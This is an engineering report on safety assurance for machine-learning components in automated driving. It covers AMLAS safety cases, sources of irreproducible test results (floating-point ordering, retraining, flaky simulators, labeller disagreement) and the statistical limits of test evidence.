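# Reproducible test evidence and functional-integrity monitoring for machine-learning components in safety cases

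## What does a safety case need from evidence about a learned component?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control have come to require one. Some systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. It is usually a neural network, and in most safety-related products its developers freeze it before release. How much the evidence about it is worth depends on whether the tests would give the same result if someone ran them again, and whether the component in service still does what the tests showed.

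### Claim, argument and evidence

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the neural network in SMIRK, a system that brakes a car automatically when a pedestrian is in its path. A forward-facing camera supplies images, the network draws a box around each pedestrian it finds, and a controller uses the boxes to decide whether to brake. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, but its code and safety argument are open to anyone.

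A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the requirement that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall find the pedestrians on or near it and determine their positions correctly. The corresponding claim is that the detector meets this requirement throughout its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the system is designed.

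No single test can settle that, so the argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, in this case that the test images resemble what the camera will see on the road, that the detector found enough of the pedestrians in those images, and that the computer in the car runs the network as the test bench ran it. If these hold, and the team has overlooked nothing else that matters, the larger claim holds too. The evidence for the smaller claims is a review of the image collection, a test report and the log of a trial on the car's own hardware. Engineers commonly draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standardised set of symbols in which claims appear as "goals", the reasoning that splits them as "strategies" and the evidence as "solutions". Other symbols record the context and the assumptions, and the argument no longer holds wherever those stop being true.

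A safety argument can look complete and still fail to persuade. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) therefore builds on earlier work that attaches a second argument, about confidence, to the links in the first. There may be doubt about the context (is the description of the roads right?), the evidence (is the test report sound?) or the inference (does a good score on these images imply safe braking?). Whether a test gives the same result on a second run bears on the soundness of the evidence, but does little to resolve doubts about the context or the inference.

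### How conventional software earns trust

The links in a safety argument are easier to inspect for conventional software. Engineers identify hazards, derive requirements from them and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Reviewers read that code, and testers compare its behaviour with a written specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists requirements tracing among the traditional methods, along with static analysis (searching a program for errors without running it), dynamic analysis (searching for errors by running it) and model checking (exhaustively searching the states a program can reach). If the brake controller must apply full pressure once the time to collision falls below some threshold, a reviewer can find the line of code that contains the threshold, and a tester can try values on either side of it.

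The detector has no such line. Its training produces numerical weights, none of which corresponds to "pedestrian", and nobody can write a specification to check them against. One high-definition colour frame holds over six million values, and no one knows how to define, in terms of those values, which frames contain a person. Developers instead provide example images with boxes drawn around people. The National Academies report concludes that the data are in effect the specification, and that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that the network should answer an image between two training examples with something between their answers. Some learning algorithms do not readily satisfy this assumption.

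The difficulty starts before data collection, when people try to specify what they want the component to do. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between their broad, partly unspoken intentions and the explicit specification. For example, "detect pedestrians" leaves unclear whether a child in a pushchair, a man lying in the road or a life-size figure on a poster counts as a pedestrian.

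Formal methods close little of this gap. For some networks, they can prove that small changes of a given kind to a given image will not alter the network's output. But they cover narrow classes of change, and according to the National Academies they do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A learned component can give a wrong output even when every part of it works as built. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency and distinguish it from a fault, although both can cause the same harm. A fault is a departure from the design, such as a broken camera cable or a memory error that corrupts a weight. If the network misses a woman in a dark coat against a dark van while the camera, chip and program are all in order, the failure is a functional insufficiency.

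Separate standards address hazards from malfunction and hazards from functional insufficiency. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts, in any industry. It covers functional safety, which it defines, as quoted in Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, as the part of overall safety that depends on such systems functioning correctly. ISO 26262, whose vocabulary is set out in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers functional safety for cars and addresses hazards from malfunction. ISO 21448 addresses risks that ISO 26262 does not cover. Its aim, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which include gaps in the specification and shortfalls in performance. In practice, as Borg and colleagues explain, a team first verifies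 the car against known hazardous scenarios, then searches for unknown ones. The team decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by estimating how often the car would meet an unknown hazardous scenario. ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks.

The distinction matters because the usual defences against faults do little against insufficiencies. A checksum can confirm that the weights are intact, but the network misses the woman even when they are. A second computer with an identical copy of the network protects against a broken chip, but it will almost certainly miss her too if it is shown the same image. The causes often lie in the data. The National Academies report describes a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Gaps in the training set, a bias towards common cases and badly drawn boxes cause similar errors, and inspecting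 the hardware will not reveal these problems.

### AMLAS, and what each stage leaves behind

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is the University of York's method for building the safety case of a learned component. By the end of each of its six stages, the team has completed a ready-made GSN argument pattern and gathered the evidence that supports the argument.

| Stage | What the team does | Main evidence |
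|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements fall to the component | The allocated requirements, with descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements on performance and robustness | The new requirements, and expert reviews or simulations that check them against stage 1 |
| 3. Data management | Specifies and gathers separate data for development, internal testing and verification | The data sets, a log of their making, and checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
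| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | A development log with reasons for each choice, and internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Tests the selected model on data that played no part in its development, and proves properties where it can | Verification results, and a justification of the test data |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model on the target hardware and tests it there | A log of deployment assumptions, a platform check and integration test results |

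Much depends on stage 2. For the pedestrian at the crossing, Hawkins and colleagues express correct placing as a limit on the network's boxes, which may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. A tester can check this limit, but it is a substitute for what people care about, and the team needs another requirement for pedestrians who get no box at all.

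Paterson and colleagues make the same translation for a stop-sign detector. Their illustrative requirements for the component are correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres of a sign, false detections in fewer than 1% of frames, and a position within 1.2 metres of the true one. For the network, they combine these into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which reflects missed objects, false alarms and the overlap between predicted and true boxes. Good performance on one of these can offset poor performance on another, so the team has to go back to the images and show that the network also meets the original requirements. The 1% limit is tolerable only because a later component combines results from many frames before the car acts. At 30 frames a second, that limit would allow a false detection about every three seconds.

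For Stage 5, AMLAS requires that people other than the developers, or at least an independent process, collect and manage the verification images, because developers who have seen the images can unintentionally tune the network to them. The images should also over-represent hard but realistic cases, such as a half-hidden object in fog and poor light. This makes the test more demanding, but it also means that the score does not estimate how often the detector will fail in ordinary traffic.

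After a failed test, the team may have to go back for more data, and experience in service can send it back as far as stage 1. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that had applied AMLAS to a decision aid for diagnosing prostate cancer. Deployment revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis: the system could correctly identify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue on its map.

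Case studies suggest that competent teams can carry out AMLAS, as Paterson and colleagues claim, but such studies cannot establish whether it makes the resulting systems safer. Borg and colleagues believe that theirs was the first comprehensive application by people outside the group that developed it. The process calls for 34 pieces of evidence, and their safety case was large even though they had deliberately kept the operational design domain minimal. They also learned that the formula for choosing among candidate networks encodes trade-offs that the whole project team needs to agree on. Other groups have applied the method to sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts. AMLAS is also limited to components that learn from labelled examples before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, and the York group covers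 the rest of the system in a companion document, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues' *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026).

### Where test evidence is weak

Most of the evidence from stages 4 to 6 comes from tests. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, argues that the assurance of autonomous AI-based systems still has gaps to close before its integrity is comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. A test's value as evidence depends on its controllability, observability and repeatability, and a learned component makes all three harder to achieve.

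Controllability, in the usual engineering sense, is testers' ability to create the conditions they want. In a simulator, they can combine low sun, wet asphalt and a child who steps out at 40 metres, which they cannot arrange on a public road, but they lose some realism. Borg and colleagues found that their synthetic images were least valid as negative examples, which teach a detector what is not a pedestrian.

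Observability is how well testers can see what the component did and whether it was right. People can learn little from a network's inner workings, and on the road a person or a better instrument has to supply the correct answer. A detector that is right for the wrong reason, like the bear classifier that relied on snow, will pass the test.

Tests tend to become less repeatable as they become more lifelike, because testers cannot easily recreate conditions they cannot control. A result is repeatable if the same team reruns the same test on the same set-up and gets the same result within a stated tolerance. It is reproducible if another team, or the same team using another set-up, gets the same result within a stated tolerance. For example, if developers test the pedestrian detector twice on one computer and the share of pedestrians it finds differs by less than half a percentage point, the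 result is repeatable at that tolerance. If an assessor elsewhere gets the same result within that tolerance on a different graphics processor, it is also reproducible. The definition includes the choice of what to compare as well as the tolerance, since two runs can find the same overall share of pedestrians and still miss different people. The strictest requirement is that outputs be bit-identical, meaning equal in every binary digit.

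Measurement science uses these words roughly as above, but other fields use them differently. Many machine-learning researchers call a result reproducible when rerunning the original code on the original data gives the same result, which is closer to repeatability here. Some disciplines also use "replicable" for a result that holds up in a new study with new data. Anyone who reads "reproducible" in a test report therefore has to check what the testers held fixed.

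An assessor who cannot reproduce the developer's result does not know whether the difference comes from the detector, the test or the computer. Even a reproducible result can be falsely reassuring if the test used the wrong images. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes the integrity of evidence, which includes the statistical spread of a result, from its validity, which includes whether the evidence is complete enough to support the judgement.

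### Functional integrity

Even a repeatable test shows only how the detector performed at the time of the test. To check whether it still performs a year later, engineers can build on two older ideas, both called integrity.

The older idea in industrial safety, from IEC 61508, is to specify separately what a safety function does and how likely the system is to perform it. The *IEC61508 Guide* calls the second part the safety integrity requirement. For example, braking for a pedestrian in the path is a function. Its safety integrity is the probability that the system performs it satisfactorily under all the stated conditions and for the stated time, according to the definition reproduced in Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the most demanding. However, Electropedia's *safety integrity* (2017), an entry in an international electrotechnical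 vocabulary, defines safety integrity as an ability instead of a probability.

A probability of this sort describes performance over a period, so the car cannot use it to decide whether to rely on the detector now. The relevant concept in satellite navigation is integrity, which Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines as the trust that users can place in the correctness of a navigation system's information, including the system's ability to warn them in time when they should not use it. A receiver can be accurate almost always and still lack integrity if the pilot gets no alarm on the rare occasions when it is wrong. Civil aviation tends to state accuracy for 95% of errors, while its integrity requirements range from 99.999% to 99.9999999%. The aviation rules that Navipedia quotes require warnings to be valid as well as timely, which is sensible because people stop heeding an alarm that is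 often false. The mechanism that does the checking is also commonly independent of the system it checks.

This report's working definition of functional integrity is the extent to which a deployed component still performs, within stated error bounds, the function for which its developers collected the evidence. The definition takes the named function and the stated conditions from IEC 61508. It also draws on navigation, where integrity concerns whether a system can be trusted at a given moment and whether it warns users when it can't.

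Intact software is neither necessary nor sufficient for functional integrity. Grit on the lens, a replacement camera with different colours or a sudden rise in electric scooter use can lower the pedestrian detector's functional integrity without any change to its software. Engineers also often store a network's weights at lower precision so that it fits the car's computer. This can change nearly every weight, yet the detector may stay within its bounds. Functional integrity also does not require the right answer in every frame. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred may be within bounds if the misses are spread across all conditions, but it may not be if nearly all of them are people crossing at night. A bound on the overall miss rate alone would not detect that concentration.

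## Why does the same test give different results?

If a tester runs the pedestrian detector twice on the same 10,000 images, the detector may miss slightly different people the second time. The processor may have added numbers in a different order, or the team may have retrained the network between runs, giving it different weights. The results of whole-car tests also depend on the simulator or test track, and every score depends on the people who decided what the right answers were. Some of these effects change only a distant decimal place in the result, while others cause a collision in a test that the car previously passed.

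### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can hold are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, and (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0. Doing the subtraction first, as in (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, gives 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that the order of operations can change the result. The hardware has worked correctly both times, because the standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies the result of each single operation and leaves the order to the program.

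Neural networks often run in 16-bit formats, which save memory and time but round more coarsely. One of them, bfloat16, keeps only eight binary digits, so the next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.008. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough to round the result up to 1.008. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is rounded away and the result is 1.

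Each value inside a network is typically the sum of hundreds or thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many threads, which are streams of instructions that run at the same time. One thread needs seven steps to add eight numbers from left to right. Four threads can do it in three steps by adding the numbers in pairs and then combining the pairs. However, they round different intermediate totals, which can change the result. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) represent each sum as a tree that shows which partial totals are added together. Two programs with equivalent trees give bit-identical results for the same inputs.

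The order of addition can change from one run to the next, even on a single chip. Some programs let each thread add its part to the total as soon as it finishes, and the order in which threads finish depends on scheduling and memory delays. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues simulated this by shuffling a million 64-bit numbers before adding them, which changed the total by less than a trillionth.

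The order can also change with the batch size, the number of images that the GPU processes together. Yang and colleagues explain that software libraries choose how to split a sum based on the dimensions of the whole calculation, so the output for one image can depend on how many others are in its batch. A driver update can also change the order, even if the program itself is unchanged, because the driver sometimes finishes translating the code into machine code when the program loads.

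Changing the chip adds further differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out that GPU types differ in the number and size of their computing units and in their memory caches, so software divides the same calculation differently to run fast on each. The arithmetic circuits differ too. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two NVIDIA chips. The L40S gave 0, while the A100 gave the correct answer, 0.0020.

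Testers often fix the random seed, the starting number that makes a computer repeat its "random" choices, but this doesn't control the order in which the computer adds numbers.

For a network that takes one image and gives one answer, the effect is usually tiny. Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured it in a small network that sorts scientific papers by subject. Even with exactly repeatable training, running the trained network with a variable order of addition changed about 12% of the output values, and the average relative change across all outputs was about three millionths. Such a change matters only in borderline cases. If the pedestrian detector reports every box with a confidence of at least 0.5, a person scored at 0.500001 could be reported in one run and missed in the next.

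### How a rounding error can grow

The errors can grow when a network's output becomes part of its next input. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the earlier ones. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model in one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another set-up, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it wrote a different word, and the rest of its answer followed from that.

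Their study is also the source of an often-quoted difference of up to nine percentage points. The team tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model always took the most probable token, so chance should have played no part. The 12 set-ups covered every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of the accuracy across these set-ups was 9.15 percentage points.

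A standard deviation describes typical spread, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger than nine points. In the six set-ups that used A100 chips, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems, or 36.7% to 53.3%. When the team switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the model solved 13 every time.

On a test of 30 problems, one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the score in bfloat16 was only about one point, even though the wording of the model's answers differed between set-ups for 99.6% of the problems. A stable score therefore doesn't show that the model's answers stayed the same.

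This was a small model from early 2025, and a pedestrian detector does not write long answers. But a self-driving car has a similar loop, in which the network's output moves the car and the car's new position determines the next camera image.

### Why retraining gives a different model

Training is a much longer loop. The developers start from random weights, then repeatedly show the network batches of examples in random order and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. A different seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, which produces a different network. A new version of a software library can also produce a different network by performing a step differently. Even if the team keeps both the same, rounding differences can enter at the first step, and every later step builds on them.

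In 2024, Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained their paper-sorting network 1,000 times on one data set of 2,708 publications, using a program with a single operation whose order of addition could vary. That variation was enough to give every run a different set of weights after ten passes through the data. All the networks had reached a similar loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

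In the same year, Srivastava and colleagues compared training on three types of GPU. The training runs diverged even with the same software version, the same seed, and the library's settings for repeatable results switched on. They warn that networks trained on different GPU types can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions.

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham et al., 2020) measured this variation in image classifiers. When only software and hardware effects could vary, identical training runs differed by up to 2.9 percentage points in overall accuracy and by up to 52.4 points in accuracy on a single class of image.

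Two networks can have the same test score but make different errors, because the score depends only on how many errors there are. Training constrains a network mainly on inputs close to its training examples, and many sets of weights fit those examples about equally well. A pedestrian in full view on a bright day resembles thousands of training images, so almost any of these networks will detect him. A woman in a dark coat against a dark van resembles very few, so whether a network detects her may depend on its starting weights.

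Suppose two networks each find 9,700 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test, and that 1,000 of the 10,000 are crossing at night. The first network misses 30 people at night and 270 by day, or 3% of each group. The second misses 150 at night and 150 by day, so its miss rate is 15% at night and 1.7% by day, although its overall miss rate is also 3%.

The average score is enough to choose between two photo-sorting programs, but a safety case concerns particular hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing an unlit road in front of a fast car. It may also rest on a review of individual errors. If engineers reviewed the first network's 300 misses and found that nearly all were people far from the car's path, they have learned nothing about the 300 people the second network misses. Breaking the score down by light and weather helps, but two networks can score equally in every listed condition and still differ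 in one that nobody listed.

Test evidence therefore applies only to the set of weights that was tested, not to the training procedure that produced them. This matters whenever a team retrains a network to correct a fault, because, as Yang and colleagues note, a retrained model can get individual examples wrong that the old version got right.

### Simulators that change their verdict

Developers test driving software in simulators because they can run thousands of dangerous situations there at little cost. Many of these tests are flaky, software engineers' term for tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail although nobody has changed anything. This happens even though a simulator with fixed seeds should, in principle, replay a scene exactly.

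Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this happens in two widely used simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. In four of their five set-ups, the car drove through a small town with other traffic. It had to stay in its lane, keep clear of other vehicles, pavements and fixed objects, and reach its destination in time. The remaining set-up, from a testing competition, had only an empty single-lane road. The team generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up, or 100 for the slowest one (Transfuser), and ran every test ten times. The table shows the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

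| Simulator and driving software | Staying in lane | Clear of vehicles | Clear of fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA with its own autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA with Pylot (several networks and a conventional controller) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA with Transfuser (one network from sensors to controls) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG with its own autopilot | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
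| BeamNG with its own autopilot, empty road | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The results for Pylot and Transfuser are the most relevant to learned components, since both systems drive with neural networks. The networks did not seem to cause the variation. When the researchers ran the networks on their own, they saw no differences between runs. They had also fixed the simulator's seeds, the timing of CARLA's traffic lights and the vehicle types in its traffic, and had made both simulators wait for the driving software at every step.

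Amini and colleagues did not isolate the remaining causes. They suspect small timing differences between the simulator and the driving software, the random noise that both simulators add to camera images, and the behaviour of other traffic. A slightly different image can change the steering slightly, which makes the next image differ more. The researchers think Pylot's conventional controller damps such differences, while Transfuser's network passes them on to the steering. This is plausible, but they tested only one system of each type and ran only 100 tests of Transfuser.

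A team can't dismiss all the odd runs as glitches. Two of the researchers watched recordings of 40 flaky tests, all in CARLA, and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets vanished and left the car in mid-air. In several others, the autopilot lost control and turned the car in circles. But many looked like ordinary driving. In one test, the car avoided the bicycle ahead of it on one run and hit it on another.

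A team that runs each test once will overlook failures. In 1,000 tests, Pylot failed to keep clear of other vehicles in 19 when each test was run once, and in 66 when the worst of ten runs was counted. The larger figure counts the situations that can end badly, so it does not estimate how often Pylot fails. Even ten runs can miss a failure, since a test that fails one time in ten will pass all ten runs about 35% of the time.

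The safety margin can also change between runs without changing the verdict. The lane-keeping verdict changed in only 12 of the 1,000 Pylot tests, but the underlying measure varied noticeably in 230.

Conventional software has flaky tests too. Amini and colleagues cite a 2018 report from Google that nearly 16% of its 4.2 million tests were flaky. Developers of conventional software can often treat a flaky test as a nuisance, and some work on self-driving cars has done the same. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and were left out of the data set. A safety case cannot leave such tests out, because a verdict is most likely to flip when the car is close to the limit of what is safe.

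Later studies suggest that the problem persists. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that a third of the scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky because of unintended variation in the simulator, such as from bugs or rendering software. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes similar trouble with a wheeled robot. The possible causes it lists include floating-point arithmetic, the physics engine, communication delays and variation in how long the robot's neural network takes to respond. The last cause is easy to miss because a network that gives the same answer every time can still change the outcome by responding slightly later.

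### The same tests in two simulators

Even if a simulator is perfectly repeatable, another simulator may give a different result. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns the driver about pedestrians but does not brake, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene contained only a straight road and a pedestrian who crossed from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to find collisions or near misses, and produced 400 such scenarios in each simulator. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios.

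The totals for the two simulators were similar, 57% and 59%, but as with the two training runs, many of the failures were different. The team then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one. Of the 229 failures from PreScan, only 78 occurred again in Pro-SiVIC. In another 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian, and in the remaining 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. Agreement was much better in the opposite direction. Of the 236 failures from Pro-SiVIC, 212 occurred again in PreScan, and the other 24 scenarios were no longer dangerous.

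To make the scenes alike, the researchers removed buildings and shadows from the PreScan scene, used the same version of PeVi and matched the sensor settings as closely as they could. They could not match the simulators' internal models of movement and sensors. The pedestrians also differed, as one was a man who swung his arms and the other was a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter. The link from Pro-SiVIC to PeVi lost about a fifth of its messages, so the team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

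PeVi failed in every generated scenario where the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more, and this was the only conclusion about its weaknesses that held in both simulators. The experiment involved no real car, so it could not show which simulator was closer to real driving. Borg and colleagues recommend that teams test in more than one simulator.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes testing a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose simulators and prioritizing the failures on which both agreed. Together, the simulators predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical vehicle, better than either did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives the reasoning behind this approach, which is that a result is less likely to be flaky if two simulators agree on it.

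Agreement between simulators is a sensible way to pick out the most credible failures, but a lack of agreement is a poor reason to dismiss the others. For PeVi, requiring agreement would have excluded 151 of the 229 failures found in PreScan, and nobody knows how many of those would have happened on a road.

### Test tracks

Simulation does not predict exactly what happens in the physical world either. *SensoDat* (2024), which presents a data set of simulated driving tests, notes that drones behave differently in simulated and real tests. But physical tests vary from run to run as well.

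A small change in road friction can change the result of a braking test. A car approaching a dummy pedestrian at 50 km/h needs about 12.3 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on, if the coefficient of friction between tyre and road is 0.8. If the coefficient drops to 0.7, perhaps because the surface is damp, the car needs about 14 metres. A car that would have stopped one metre short of the dummy now hits it, even though the detector behaved identically. Detecting the dummy a tenth of a second later would add another 1.4 metres.

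The detector will not behave exactly the same way in every run because it never receives the same image twice. The sun moves, a cloud passes, the dummy's clothing shifts in the wind, and the car starts a few centimetres further to the left. The results cannot be bit-identical, so the testers need a tolerance on a physical quantity, such as the distance at which the car first detects the dummy. Recording that distance also gives more information than recording only a pass or fail. If the detection distance ranges from 38 to 52 metres over ten runs and the car needs 35 metres to react and stop, all ten runs pass, but the smallest margin is only three metres.

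Testers can find the source of such a spread by recording the camera images and replaying them through the same network. If the replay gives the same detections as the original run, the differences between runs came from the track, not the computer.

### People who supply the right answers

Every score compares the detector's output with the correct answer, called ground truth. This answer usually comes from a person, and people differ in their judgement. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* notes that developers rely on experts to judge whether a simulated car behaved correctly, and that these judgements depend on the experts' experience and can be subjective.

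The same applies to the boxes that people draw around pedestrians. Under the example requirement from AMLAS, the detector's box may be at most 10% too large in any dimension. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a person half a metre wide who stands 50 metres away is about 17 pixels wide, so the 10% allowance is less than two pixels. If two people labelling the image place the edge of a blurred coat two pixels apart, the same detector box can pass against one label and fail against the other.

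People may also disagree about whether there is anyone to detect. Suppose one labeller marks 1,000 pedestrians in a set of images and the detector finds 950 of them, or 95%. A more careful labeller marks the same 1,000 and another 20 who are distant or half hidden, and the detector finds five of those. Its score is now 955 out of 1,020, or 93.6%. If the requirement was 95%, the same network tested on the same images passes with the first set of labels and fails with the second.

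Disagreement between labellers limits what a test can show. If two competent labellers disagree about 2% of the people in the images, the test cannot establish that the detector misses fewer than 1%, however many images the team adds. The disputed examples are also likely to be the difficult ones that matter most in a safety case, such as a child behind a parked car or a person at the edge of a streetlight's reach.

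Once the labels are fixed, every rerun of the test uses the same ones, so label errors do not show up as variation between results. The team needs a second person to label some of the images independently to find out how common the errors are.

### What a team can remove and what it can only measure

Variation from arithmetic is the easiest to remove. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells verifiable AI services, reports bit-identical reruns of language models when the chip type, drivers and libraries are fixed. Yang and colleagues describe how the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, made its training deterministic from end to end. Badash and colleagues reproduced a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Such methods often slow computation or require engineering effort, but they show that rounding differences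 can be avoided.

| Source | What a team can remove | What it can only measure |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Nearly all of it, by fixing the chip type, software, batch size and order | The effect of moving to a chip or library whose arithmetic nobody has matched |
| Training | Random choices, by fixing the seed, and rounding differences, by fixing the order of addition | How much the network's errors depend on the seed |
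| Simulator | Uncontrolled seeds, bugs and many timing differences | Error in the models of physics and sensors, and disagreement with other simulators |
| Test track | Large errors in speed, path and timing | The effects of light, weather, friction and wear |
| Labels | Vague instructions to labellers | Disagreement that remains under clear instructions |

Whether a team should remove a source of variation depends partly on whether it also occurs in the real car. Lost messages between a simulator and the driving software are a defect of the test equipment if the real car has no such link, and fixing them improves the test. Image noise, however, also occurs in real cameras. If the team switches it off or replays the same noise every time, the simulated car will pass the bicycle in the same way on every run. The test is then repeatable, but it covers only one of the many ways the encounter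 could unfold on the road. It is better to hold the noise constant while looking for a bug, and to vary it, with a recorded seed for each run, when measuring how often the car hits the bicycle.

If developers fix the training seed, they can rebuild the same network, which helps an assessor check their work. But to learn whether the next retrained version might miss five times as many people at night, they have to train several networks with different seeds and compare their errors under each condition.

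## What does a repeatable test result establish?

A team can make the pedestrian detector give the same score on every run by fixing the chip, the software and the order of addition, but that score can still be wrong. One of the two networks compared earlier misses 1.7% of pedestrians by day and 15% at night. If the team tests it only on daytime images, the network will find 98.3% of pedestrians on every run, and repeating the test will not reveal how many it misses at night.

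Statisticians call an error that repeats across runs bias. Averaging many runs reduces random error but not bias. Wrong labels, a simulated road with too much grip and a mistake in the scoring program all cause errors that repeat exactly. A repeatable result is valid evidence only if it also supports the claim it is used for.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, express the gap between a safety claim and a test result as an equation. The claim concerns the share of situations in the operational design domain, weighted by how often they occur, in which the system behaves safely. The test measures the share of a finite set of images for which the network's output has a property that a program can check, such as a correctly placed bounding box. A team that uses the test to support the claim has to justify substituting images for situations and correct boxes for safe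 behaviour.

### How many trials without a failure are enough?

Even with a perfectly representative test, the number of trials limits what a team can claim. If the detector fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing 3,000 trials in a row is about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. A team that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

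The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p.

Driving requires very large test distances. Burton and colleagues use a figure of 3.85 million km between collisions in their paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. To show with 95% confidence that a car averages at least that distance between collisions, a team needs to drive three times as far, about 11.6 million km, without a collision. This would take a hundred test cars, each covering 50,000 km a year, more than two years. If one collision occurs, the required distance rises to about 18.3 million km.

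A car that is safer than required can easily fail this test. If its true average is 11.6 million km between collisions, three times the requirement, it has only a 37% chance of driving that far without one. When the developers change the software, they have to start counting again unless they can argue that the old kilometres still apply. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "approval trap" for building the car first and then trying to prove it safe by driving it until the statistics suffice.

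Only independent trials count under the rule, and rerunning a repeatable test adds none. A detector that passes the same 3,000 images ten times has still passed only 3,000 trials. Similarly, 30 video frames of one man crossing the road are closer to one trial than to 30. If 3,000 frames show only 100 separate encounters, a test with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below 3%, not below 0.1%.

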